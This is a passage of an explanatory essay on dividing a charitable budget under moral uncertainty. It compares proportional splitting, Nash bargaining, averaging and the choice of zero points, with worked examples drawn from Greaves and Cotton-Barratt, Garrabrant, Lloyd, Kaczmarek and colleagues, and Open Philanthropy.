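Linear utilities aren't essential. If every hypothesis has square-root utility, the Nash product of each division is the square root of its value in the linear case, so 60/30/10 is still best. Averaging gives 78/20/2. If every hypothesis instead has the exponential utility $1 - e^{-0.01x}$, the Nash product gives about 56/32/12, while averaging gives 85/15/0. Logarithmic utility is a problem for this version of the rule because it makes the utility of receiving nothing minus infinity, which can't serve as a zero point.

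The result changes if the hypotheses' utility functions have different curvatures. Lloyd describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and has square-root utility, and 40% in one that favours future generations and has linear utility. If utility is measured from each theory's worst outcome, the Nash product is $h^{0.3}(1-h)^{0.4}$, where $h$ is the share for health. This is largest at $h = 0.3/0.7$, so health gets 43% instead of 60%. A risk-averse theory gains less from moving from half the money to all of it, so the bargain gives it a smaller share. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's share.

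### The possible selves who own the money

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about how rational agents should make decisions, reached a similar rule by thinking about bets. His essay series *Geometric Rationality* groups together several methods, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, that tend to maximize a *geometric expectation*, which multiplies the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability, instead of adding them up.

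Suppose someone has \$100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. Garrabrant imagines two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and gives them stakes of 60% and 40% in the decision. A person who maximizes expected money puts everything on heads. Garrabrant sees this as seizing \$40 from the tails self because the heads self is more likely to exist and so can make better use of it. If each self controls its own share, \$60 goes on heads and \$40 on tails, which is equivalent to the Kelly bet of \$20 on heads.

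This argument doesn't require a long series of bets, reinvested winnings or diminishing returns to money. It therefore avoids the conditions that kept the growth argument for Kelly betting from applying to value hypotheses.

Ownership alone can waste money when betting has a cost. If a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar, the two separate bets leave \$117 after heads and \$78 after tails. A single bet of about \$17.90 on heads also leaves \$117 after heads, but \$82 after tails. Garrabrant has the selves bargain over the bet, with having no money as the zero point, and maximizing the Nash product gives the single bet.

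Garrabrant also likes that splitting by credence gives the same totals however people group themselves. Suppose two donors have 100 units each, and their credences in the hypotheses favouring poverty, animals and art are 60/30/10 and 10/80/10. If both split by credence, they give 70 units to poverty, 110 to animals and 20 to art. A joint fund of 200 units that averages their credences gives the same amounts. If the donors instead followed their favourite hypotheses, they would give 100 units each to poverty and animals on their own, but their joint fund would give all 200 to animals. Garrabrant compares this difference to the one between proportional representation and majority rule.

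### Ownership and trade

Kaczmarek and colleagues start their Moral Marketplace Theory by giving each moral theory an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the budget equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their money as they like or make contracts with each other, but they sign only if both sides prefer the contract to spending separately. Jane's representatives have nothing to offer each other, so 60% of her money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Because each side spends what it owns, the split doesn't depend on either theory's curvature. In Lloyd's example, health would keep its 60%. Contracts matter when the representatives can do better together, as when their separate spending would cancel out.

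Lloyd, whose own theory is similar, compares moral uncertainty to scarcity. If Jane had unlimited money, she could fund both causes fully and wouldn't need to choose. Societies often deal with scarcity by giving people property and letting them trade, and Lloyd thinks a morally uncertain agent can do the same. The initial division can be fair, and trade then makes each side better off by its own standards. He adds that moral uncertainty often feels like being pulled in different directions by different parts of oneself.

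One of his examples shows why an agent might not split every budget. An agent with 50% credence in each of two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. On the first theory, a project available only now is worth 10 per unit spent. On the second, a project available only later is worth the same. Each of these projects is worth only 1 per unit on the other theory, and a third project, available both times, is worth 2 per unit on both theories. If the theories' representatives split each budget equally and spend their shares separately, the outcome is worth 750 on both theories. If the first theory's representative controls the whole of the first budget and the second's controls the whole of the second, the outcome is worth 1,100 on both.

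Ownership also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved for his dream car but is asked to give the money to a malaria charity. He mostly believes that he may keep it, but has some credence in a theory on which keeping it is seriously wrong. Giving is permissible on both views, so avoiding any risk of wrongdoing seems to require him to give everything. In the marketplace, if his credence in the demanding theory is 10%, he has to give only 10% of the money, although he may give more.

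### A funder that spreads its money over worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted a policy of *worldview diversification*, which means putting significant resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving farm animal welfare, or reducing the risk of global catastrophes. The funder's 2016 explanation of the policy doesn't specify how to divide the money, so the shares needn't match the funder's credences in the worldviews.

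Much of its case rests on diminishing returns. It estimated that in some causes, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews offers opportunities five times as good as each of the others. Funding all ten equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10. If returns followed this pattern throughout, the curvature would be about 0.7, and averaging would divide the running example's budget roughly 69/26/5.

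Open Philanthropy also gives an argument from fairness. It imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the others should support everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish strongly. Under the same estimate of returns, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain a great deal. The agreement doesn't require a common scale for comparing the values, and Open Philanthropy doubts that such a scale is always possible.

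Other reasons are practical. A funder that builds up staff and knowledge in several fields can change direction if it changes its mind. It is also useful to donors with different views.

Early on, the funder invested in each cause until returns diminished strongly or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. It used cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark for its grants. At the time, it had enough money for every grant that met its standards, so it didn't have to take much from one worldview to fund another. It later assumed logarithmic returns to grantmaking by default, which would support shares equal to credences only if the worldviews also had equal weights.

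Open Philanthropy doesn't recommend that an individual who gives \$100, or even \$100,000, a year diversify. This makes sense if the main reason to split is diminishing returns, which hardly affect a small donor. If worldviews had a claim to a share, their claim on a small budget would be just as strong.

### Splitting the money or holding a lottery

Oddly, the bargaining rule can rank a lottery for the whole budget equally with splitting the money. Suppose a lottery gives all 100 units to poverty with probability 60%, to animals with probability 30% and to art with probability 10%. With linear utilities, the expected gains under the three hypotheses are 60, 30 and 10, the same as the gains from splitting the money in those proportions. The Nash product is therefore 40.7 in both cases.

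The rule takes the logarithm of the expected gain under each hypothesis, whereas an agent with logarithmic utility takes the logarithm of what each aim actually receives. That agent considers the lottery infinitely bad because it always leaves two aims with nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount. They conclude that the Nash rule doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting, and that averaging handles the case better. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their intuition about the lottery. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of averaging. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the milder conclusion in the version published in 2024 is that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor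 clearly inferior.

One defence is that if many donors each held such a lottery, their combined giving would be close to a split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. Lloyd makes a related point about a single budget. If the agent holds a separate lottery for each of its 100 units, poverty gets 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The more finely the agent divides the budget, the closer the result comes to proportional shares. This helps to justify splitting when money is divisible, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lottery over the whole budget.

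Even slightly diminishing returns break the tie in favor of splitting. If every hypothesis has utility $x^{0.9}$, giving 60 units to poverty for certain has a utility of 39.8, while a 60% chance of 100 units has an expected utility of 37.9. Splitting is better for the other two aims as well. But if returns increase slightly, as with $x^{1.1}$, the lottery is better under every hypothesis and the Nash rule selects it.

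The marketplace approach starts from the split and departs from it only if a contract would improve on it. With linear utilities, a lottery is no improvement, so the agent can divide the money. Lotteries become relevant again when the agent can't divide anything. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. If each theory has a chance of deciding equal to its credence, there is a 10% chance that the man dies. One of the three authors finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers an alternative in which the agent takes the action that the lottery would be most likely to select.

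### The independence axiom

The Nash rule also breaks the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if an agent likes option L at least as much as option M, replacing L with M in a gamble must not make the agent like the gamble more. The gamble's other possible result stays the same, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three standard axioms as relatively uncontroversial and this one as doing "enormous structural work".

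In James's case, giving all 100 units to poverty and giving them all to animals both have a Nash product of zero, so the rule is indifferent between them. By the independence axiom, any lottery between the two should be equally good. But a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second has a Nash product of $60^{0.6} \times 40^{0.4}$, or about 51, so the rule prefers the lottery and violates the axiom.

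The violation can be costly. Suppose James holds this lottery and it gives everything to animals. If he applies the rule again, that result is worth zero, while a new lottery with 90 units is worth about 46. He would therefore pay 10 units to draw again. He would feel the same about the next result, and could go on paying until almost nothing was left for either cause.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from averaging must break one of the axioms. Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires independence. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection is that the axiom conflicts with the seemingly rational Allais and Ellsberg preferences. In Allais's examples, people give extra weight to certainty, and in Ellsberg's,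 they avoid gambles with unknown odds.

Garrabrant deliberately rejects the axiom for the sake of fairness. In the main example, a married couple must choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. The numbers below are illustrative and give both partners equal influence.

| Plan | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
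|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| California | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 17.2 | 34.4 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already expects to do very well and it is Alice's turn to get something. The chance of California is the same in both plans, so under the independence axiom it shouldn't change their choice between Atlanta and Boston.

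Now suppose the offer doesn't come, and they can switch to Boston for a small fee. A couple who redid the calculation at this point would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuses, because they still count how well Bob would have done if the offer had come. An agent that keeps to the plan it made in advance like this is called *updateless*, and James could use the same policy to stop paying for new lotteries.

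This protects the agent from exploitation, but it also requires James to accept the result if the lottery gives everything to animals. The people who objected to the lottery would presumably object to that too. Bob could likewise complain that a job he didn't get is no compensation for living in Atlanta. The economist John Harsanyi showed in the 1950s that if Alice, Bob and the couple as a whole all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the couple is indifferent whenever both partners are, the couple's utility must be a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. A couple that keeps the axiom then can't favour Alice just because Bob has better prospects elsewhere.

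A December 2025 reconstruction of Garrabrant's view tries to build a complete agent out of smaller parts that bargain. It shows that lotteries and splits are closely related. *Thompson sampling*, a method for learning by trial and error, picks each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. If the agent can divide its money instead of picking a single action, these probabilities become shares, and with suitable bets the result is Kelly betting.

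The reconstruction also shows that when two groups bargain, the result generally differs from what all their members would agree on as a single group, because each group compares a deal with what it could achieve alone. Garrabrant's point that grouping doesn't matter therefore holds for simple splits but not for all bargaining. The reconstruction does not show how to guarantee that an agent without the independence axiom can never be exploited. Such an agent has to remember which plan it is following, and finding a new option can change its preference between two old ones.

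### Whether a false hypothesis can have a claim

A more basic objection is that only people or other beings can own things or be treated unfairly. If only poverty relief matters and the agent gives it all 100 units, the art hypothesis isn't wronged by getting nothing. If the agent gives art 10 units instead, those units are wasted. With linear utilities, dividing the budget in proportion to credence lowers expected choiceworthiness in the running example from 60 to 46.

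Kaczmarek and colleagues use ownership as a model of compromise, and quote MacAskill's comparison with social choice, which seeks the best compromise between people with competing preferences. But people lose something when a decision goes against them, whether or not their preferences are correct, while a false theory has no interests for a compromise to protect.

Lloyd's model also treats a theory's claim as less secure than ordinary property, which a person keeps even when others stop agreeing with them. If the agent stops believing a theory, the theory's representative loses its share and any contracts it made no longer count, because Lloyd thinks an agent shouldn't be bound by views it has given up.

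The objection is weaker when real people support the hypotheses. Szabo and Modgil mostly interpret credences as the proportions of a population that endorse each theory. On that interpretation, if the budget is the population's money, its members can have a claim to part of it. The agreement that Open Philanthropy imagines is also between people. But these cases are about fairness to supporters, and the share of people who support a theory may differ greatly from one agent's credence in it.

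Lloyd also considers whether the attraction of proportional shares is just a bias. Some savers spread their money evenly over the funds they are offered, so they put four-fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, but only one-fifth when the numbers are reversed. In some experiments, people also divide resources in proportion to the probabilities of ordinary events. Lloyd agrees that these choices look like mistakes, but reports that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better.

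He gives three reasons for treating moral and factual uncertainty differently. First, moral theories lack a common scale. Second, the same theory is right every time, so luck doesn't average out over many decisions. Third, moral theories can disagree about how to handle risk. If moral uncertainty had to follow the same rule as factual uncertainty, an agent unsure about that rule would also be unsure how to handle its moral uncertainty, and so on without end.

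These reasons challenge the case for averaging more than they show that theories have claims to the budget. The point about repeated decisions also has limited force here, because an agent can maximize expected value in a single decision without relying on the long run.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure that one medicine works and 40% sure that another does. Exactly one of them works, and each dose of it saves a life. Splitting 100 doses 60/40 saves 52 lives on average, while using only the first medicine saves 60. Few people would think the second medicine has a claim to 40 doses. Garrabrant's argument about possible selves seems to support the split if it covers facts about medicine as well as coins. In reply to a similar worry, Garrabrant would still allow ordinary averaging in areas where fairness isn't needed, but the agent then has to decide which areas those are.

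Kaczmarek and colleagues can avoid the problem by giving only moral theories a claim to the budget, but the agent then needs to know which of its doubts are moral. Sophie couldn't tell which kind of doubt she had about chickens, so she wouldn't know whether to split her money or concentrate it. Open Philanthropy has the same difficulty with its worldviews, because each combines beliefs about facts, values and methods that the organization finds hard to separate.

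## Setting the zero point and handling aims that overlap or conflict

Spending on one aim can help or harm others. Relieving poverty may harm animals if richer people eat more meat, and some projects do good under several hypotheses at once. The proportional formula assumes there are no such effects. The sum of logarithms behind it still works in many of these cases, but the agent has to take the logarithm of how good the whole outcome is under each hypothesis, rather than of the money spent on that hypothesis's aim. The agent also has to choose the zero point from which to measure that good.

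### Where the gains start

For Jane, the donor in Kaczmarek and colleagues, each theory favours a different charity and counts it as worth five times as much as the other. If she gives $d$ per cent of her money to deworming, the split scores $100 + 4d$ on the theory she holds with 60% credence and $500 - 4d$ on its rival. Averaging gave all her money to deworming, while the Nash product gave it 60%, a share that depends on where the zero point is set.

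If zero means that Jane spends nothing, the scores are themselves the gains, and she maximizes

$$0.6 \ln(100 + 4d) + 0.4 \ln(500 - 4d).$$

The derivative is zero when $0.6/(100+4d) = 0.4/(500-4d)$. Cross-multiplying gives $300 - 2.4d = 40 + 1.6d$, so $d = 65$. The earlier answer was 60 because gains were measured from 100, the score of each theory's worst allocation. In general, if she measures both gains from a score of $z$, the best $d$ is $65 - z/20$, up to a maximum of 100.

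| Zero point ($z$) | Share for deworming |
|---|---|
| −700 | 100% |
| −200 | 75% |
| 0 (nothing spent) | 65% |
| 100 (each theory's worst allocation) | 60% |
| 200 | 55% |

Deworming gets 65% because the theories overlap. Since $100 + 4d = 4(25 + d)$, the value that each theory places on the other's charity has the same effect as another funder having already given 25 units to each charity. The total is then 150 units, and deworming's 60% share is 90, so 65 must come from the budget. More overlap moves the split further towards the more likely theory's charity. If each theory valued its own charity only twice as much as the other, deworming would get 80%, and at one and a half times or less it would get the whole budget.

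The share also rises as the zero point falls, because the possible outcomes then lie on a straighter part of the logarithmic curve. With a low enough zero point, the rule gives the same answer as averaging.

If the logarithm describes diminishing returns, the zero point must be an outcome so bad that a small improvement on it is worth almost any sacrifice. "Jane gives nothing" is rarely that bad, since other people usually fund the same causes. If the logarithm comes from bargaining, the zero point is part of the bargaining rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would accept whichever simple choice leads to satisfactory verdicts. They consider the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence, and doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from each theory's representative spending its own share. In Jane's case, using doing nothing as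 the zero point gives 65%, while the other three choices give 60%.

That disagreement is minor. With the zero point set at no spending, choosing 60% instead of 65% is as bad as losing about 0.2% of the budget. The zero point matters much more when some options leave a hypothesis close to or below it.

### Gains of zero or less

Because a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, an option that leaves any hypothesis at its zero point scores minus infinity, however low the credence in that hypothesis. The rule can't rank such options against each other. In the running example, it gives 60/40/0 the same score as spending one unit on art and wasting the other 99.

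A gain below zero has no score, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Multiplying the gains doesn't solve the problem, because two losses of 5 have the same product, 25, as two gains of 5. The agent therefore has to discard every option that leaves any hypothesis below its zero point, which effectively gives each hypothesis a veto.

This veto can redirect most of the budget. Suppose an agent with 100 units to spend has 99% credence that reducing poverty is what matters, and 1% credence in a hypothesis on which each unit spent on poverty does two units of harm and each unit spent on some other project does one unit of good. If zero is the value of spending nothing, the agent must put at least two-thirds of its budget into the other project to cancel the harm, and the best division is 33 units for poverty and 67 for the other project. If zero is instead the value of each hypothesis's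 worst allocation, the best division is 99 units for poverty and 1 for the other project.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same weakness more generally. The Nash product prevents a theory from gaining influence by assigning higher stakes, but a badly chosen zero point can still let a theory with 1% credence determine the outcome. This can also happen if the zero point is far below every available option on the likelier theory. The gain on that theory is then large whatever the agent does, so the differences between the options hardly affect its logarithm. An agent that adds a constant to its scores to remove negative numbers moves the zero point and can cause the same problem.

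Using the worst allocation as zero has a drawback too, because an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, a grant-maker torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all species and one that counts only human welfare. He has applications to fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, and the eradication of a local disease that affects people and some animals. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. The table shows the product of each option's gains over the worst option under each theory, assuming equal credences.

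| Grant | All species | Humans only | Product without rat study | Product with rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 × 0 = 0 |

The rat study lowers the zero point of the all-species theory by 60. Disease eradication is still 5 points better than cash transfers on that theory, but 65 against 60 is a small proportional difference, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring from the worst option that is not *dominated*, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every theory and better on one. This excludes the rat study, because disease eradication is better on both theories. However, an option that was terrible for humans but slightly better for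 animals than the leaflets would still move the zero point. An agent that uses this rule should therefore check whether its answer changes when it deletes options it would never choose.

### Projects that serve several aims

Sometimes no hypothesis ranks an option first, but all of them rank it highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories and three options. The first option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the middle option scores 0.7 on both, and the last scores 0 on the first theory and 1 on the second. If scores are measured from each theory's worst outcome, the middle option gets the whole budget whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

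To see why, let $p$ be the credence in the first theory, and suppose the agent moves a small fraction $t$ of the budget from the middle option to the first theory's favourite. The first theory's gain rises to $0.7 + 0.3t$ and the second's falls to $0.7 - 0.7t$. The sum of logarithms changes by about

$$t\left(\frac{0.3p}{0.7} - (1-p)\right),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.7. Above that, money moves gradually. At 80% credence, a third of the budget goes to the first theory's favourite and two-thirds to the compromise. Averaging also picks the compromise between 30% and 70%, if the two theories share a scale, but it switches the whole budget to the favourite just above 70%. So logarithms aren't necessary to justify a good compromise.

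Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, give a condition that covers any pattern of overlap. They study people who pool their money for shared projects and divide it by the Nash product, with each person's contribution as the exponent. Utility is linear in money, and zero means nothing spent. With credences in place of contributions, every project $x$ that receives money satisfies

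$$\sum_i p_i \frac{v_i(x)}{\bar u_i} = 1,$$

where $v_i(x)$ is the value of a unit spent on project $x$ according to hypothesis $i$, and $\bar u_i$ is the average value of a unit across the whole budget. For a project that receives nothing, the sum is at most 1. In Jane's case the averages at 65% are 3.6 and 2.4, so deworming scores $0.6 \times 5/3.6 + 0.4 \times 1/2.4 = 1$. Soup kitchens score 1 as well.

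For an agent that starts with separate aims and proportional shares, the condition leads to a simple test. A new project's score under each hypothesis is the value of a unit of money spent on it, as a fraction of the value of a unit spent on that hypothesis's own aim. The project should get some money if its scores add up to more than 1, whatever the credences.

Suppose a project in the running example does half as much good as the best alternative under all three hypotheses. Its total is 1.5, so it qualifies. The best division gives it 80 units and poverty the other 20. Poverty's gain is then 20 + 40 = 60, the same as under the 60/30/10 split, while animals' gain rises from 30 to 40 and art's from 10 to 40. If the project did 60% as much good under each hypothesis, it would get the whole budget. Averaging on a common scale would put everything into poverty unless the project did at least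 60% as much good.

When there are many projects, the agent can find the best division by repeated adjustment. It starts with any division that gives every project something. Each hypothesis then gets a share equal to its credence, and the agent divides that share among the projects in proportion to the good each one currently does under that hypothesis. The agent adds up the results to get a new division, then repeats the process. Brandl and colleagues prove that this process approaches the best division whenever there is a single best one. If Jane starts with 50% for deworming, its share rises to about 57%, 60% and 62% in the next three rounds and approaches 65%.

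The procedure also shows which hypothesis's share funds each project. At the final division, about 11 of the 40 units belonging to the soup-kitchen theory go to deworming. The rule never spends a hypothesis's share on a project that is worthless under that hypothesis, but it does spend some of the share on the project that ranks second. Brandl and colleagues prove that a stronger guarantee, that each party's share goes only to its favourite projects, can rule out divisions that would be better for everyone.

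When aims overlap, people can gain by pretending to like a popular project less than they do, because the rule then gives more money to other projects they like. If Jane scored deworming as worthless under her second theory, soup kitchens would get 50% of her money instead of 35%. This matters little if one honest agent scores every hypothesis, but it is a concern for an organization where a different staff member speaks for each one.

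### Aims that work against each other

Suppose each unit spent on poverty in the running example also undoes 0.2 units of good for animals. The value under the animal hypothesis is then $x_2 - 0.2x_1$. If zero means nothing spent, the agent maximizes

$$0.6 \ln x_1 + 0.3 \ln(x_2 - 0.2x_1) + 0.1 \ln x_3.$$

Each unit of poverty relief now effectively costs 1.2 units, because the agent must spend another 0.2 to repair the damage. Poverty's 60 units therefore pay for 50 units of relief and 10 units of repairs, which makes the division 50/40/10.

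With each hypothesis's worst allocation as zero, the division is 60/28/12. The animal hypothesis's zero is now the outcome in which all the money goes to poverty and does its full harm, so part of its gain is avoiding that harm. If each representative spends its own share, the amounts stay at 60/30/10, but the net good for animals is only 18. The representatives can't improve on this by contract unless there is a less harmful way to relieve poverty. The choice of zero point therefore determines which hypothesis bears the harm from a side effect, and an agent should settle that question before calculating any shares.

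In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, the conflict is total. Jane has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and 50% in anti-natalism, on which creating people is seriously wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or malaria nets. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the fractions of her money that go to each, the scores are

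$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad \text{and} \quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

Splitting her money evenly between the first two charities scores zero on both theories, the same as spending nothing. Giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both, although it is neither theory's first choice. Neither representative has a reason to switch to nets on its own, because whatever the other does, a dollar for its own favourite charity is worth more to it than a dollar for nets. They need an agreement, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash product to choose one. With the zero point set at 0 for both theories, the product is $(3m)^2 - (10f - 10c)^2$, which is largest when all the money buys nets.

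Unequal credences make the agreement less even. With 60% credence in total utilitarianism, separate spending would create more people than it prevented, scoring 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. From those scores, the bargain gives about 12% to the fertility initiative and 88% to nets. Averaging gives everything to nets until credence in one theory passes 65%, then everything to the charity that theory ranks highest.

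An agent that applied the logarithm to the money labelled for each aim would miss all of this, because it would count 50 units for each theory and conclude that both were doing well. Before dividing a budget, the agent should work out what the combined spending would achieve under every hypothesis, including the effects that cancel out.

### Choices with no middle option

The proportional rule gives no answer if the agent has nothing to divide. In the trolley case, the agent has 10% credence that it should push the man and 90% that it must not. Even a halfway option would not be a compromise here. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that holding only the man's legs over the track, to save one of the two strangers, would still violate his rights according to the theory that forbids pushing him.

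A sum of logarithms doesn't help much here. If each theory's gains are measured from its worst outcome, pushing gives one theory no gain and refraining gives the other none, so both options score minus infinity. Only lotteries between them have a finite score, and the best one is again a 10% chance of pushing him. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) calls the Nash solution irrational because it can select a coin flip between two results when it would select neither result on its own.

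Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that the agent imagine delegates for each theory, in proportion to its credences, who negotiate as if a lottery among their votes will decide. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions. But the agent actually takes the option with the most votes, so it never does something that almost every delegate opposes. In the trolley case, it leaves the man alone. The drawback is that when no compromise exists, the agent never acts on a theory with 10% credence, however many such choices it faces.

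An agent that can divide a resource can't always divide the benefit. In Mining Safari, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent has enough bricks to block one shaft. If it splits the bricks between the shafts, the water washes them in and kills every animal. If it blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, which gives all the animals the same status, and Shelly Kagan's, on which saving a canary is assumed here to be worth a quarter as much as saving a giraffe.

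| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 128 |
| Split the bricks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks in proportion to credence is the worst option on both views. A coin flip between the two shafts has expected scores of 15 and 7.5, so blocking neither is better on both views. Blocking neither also has the largest product. Averaging narrowly favours the canaries' shaft, but only if a saved giraffe counts the same on both views.

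A choice between indivisible options can still include a compromise. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her credence is 40% that the pork is permissible, 50% that the clams are and 30% that the curry is. They think her delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it, while most object to the pork and some to the clams. An agent with an indivisible choice should therefore look for options that are nearly as good as the best under every hypothesis before it considers a lottery.

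### Judging decisions separately or together

The most serious problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise for the Nash rule concerns how an agent groups its decisions. In their example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give \$1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism ranks killing one slightly above letting two die, and reducing extinction risk far above helping the homeless. The common-sense theory ranks killing one much lower than letting two die, and helping the homeless slightly above reducing extinction risk. Each cell gives the score on total utilitarianism first and then on common sense.

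| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Support the homeless** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the decisions separately, the theories disagree about each one and neither decision has a middle option, so under the Nash rule she flips a coin for each. Her expected score is zero on both theories, but there is a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and supports the homeless, which scores −9 on both.

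If she considers them together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. She follows each theory on the issue that is most important according to it, and the outcome scores 9 on both. The worst score among the undominated options is −10 on each theory. Measured from that zero point, this outcome achieves 95% of the largest possible gain on both. By the same calculation as for the compromise worth 0.7, it is the best choice at any credence between 5% and 95%.

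Averaging these scores gives the same answer whether Jenny treats the decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this in favour of averaging, because the choice of how to group decisions seems arbitrary. The only grouping that clearly isn't arbitrary would cover everything the agent will ever decide, which is impractical. Newberry and Ord note that deciding separately can produce a sequence of choices that is worse on every theory than another the agent could have chosen, while a single decision about everything is too complex to solve. They recommend using common sense to decide which choices to consider together.

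Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, which is that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Almost anyone can decide on both of Jenny's questions at once, so under this rule she should consider them together, which is the right result. Nobody, though, can settle every choice for the rest of their life. The rule also means that two agents with the same credences and choices may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

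Lloyd illustrates how grouping matters for budgets with Kathleen, who has to decide how to use both her working life and her money. She is torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations. If she divides each resource separately, part of her time and part of her money go to each cause. But suppose the world mainly needs health donations on the first theory and more climate researchers on the second. The theories' representatives can then trade time for money, so that Kathleen spends more of her career on climate research and gives all her donations to health charities. If climate research requires a full career, the trade may fail. She might then do better to earn as much as she can in another job and divide her donations in proportion to her credences.

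In practice, an agent can first work out each decision separately and then look for trades between them. If giving way on one decision in return for another would be better under every hypothesis, as it is for Jenny, the agent should make both decisions together.

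## Setting the credences and revising them

Every division of the 100 units so far has assumed three hypotheses with credences of 60%, 30% and 10%. A real agent has to choose its own hypotheses and credences, decide how far to trust those numbers, and revise them as it learns more.

### How finely to divide the list

The poverty hypothesis could include two views, one that poor people's health is what matters and the other that their income is. Suppose the agent lists these as separate hypotheses, splitting the 60% credence equally between them, and that money for one aim does nothing for the other. Under log utility the amounts become 30, 30, 30 and 10, so health and income together get the 60 units that poverty had before. At any other curvature their joint share changes, and it changes more if the agent divides the hypothesis further.

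| Curvature | One hypothesis at 60% | Two at 30% | Six at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 78% | 64% | 38% |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 47% | 56% | 69% |

If health and income share $X$ units equally, they add $0.6\ln(X/2)$ to the total that the agent maximizes. This equals $0.6\ln X$ minus a constant, which doesn't affect the choice. With the other power utility functions, halving the amount multiplies utility by $2^{\gamma-1}$, which acts as a weight on the pair and equals 2 at $\gamma = 2$ and about 0.71 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

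Listing the same aim twice is different because it leaves the best division unchanged at every curvature. If both entries are served by exactly the same spending, their utilities add up to $0.3u(x) + 0.3u(x) = 0.6u(x)$. An agent should therefore merge identical aims before calculating. At $\gamma = 2$, applying the formula for separate aims to a list with duplicates would give poverty 56 units instead of 47. Under log utility this mistake does no harm, because the two copies get 30 units each, and a single entry would get the same total of 60.

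Rules that follow the likeliest theory are much more sensitive to the list of theories than the proportional rule is. Lloyd imagines an agent with 1% credence in each of 98 theories that all rank option A best and option B worst, and 2% in one theory that ranks them in reverse. The favourite-theory rule picks B. The proportional rule would give B 2% of a budget divided between A and B.

This is an advantage of log utility, since there is rarely a correct number of versions of a moral view. An agent that uses another curvature has to defend its way of counting them. At very high curvatures, the number of entries almost entirely determines how the budget is divided.

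### Very small credences

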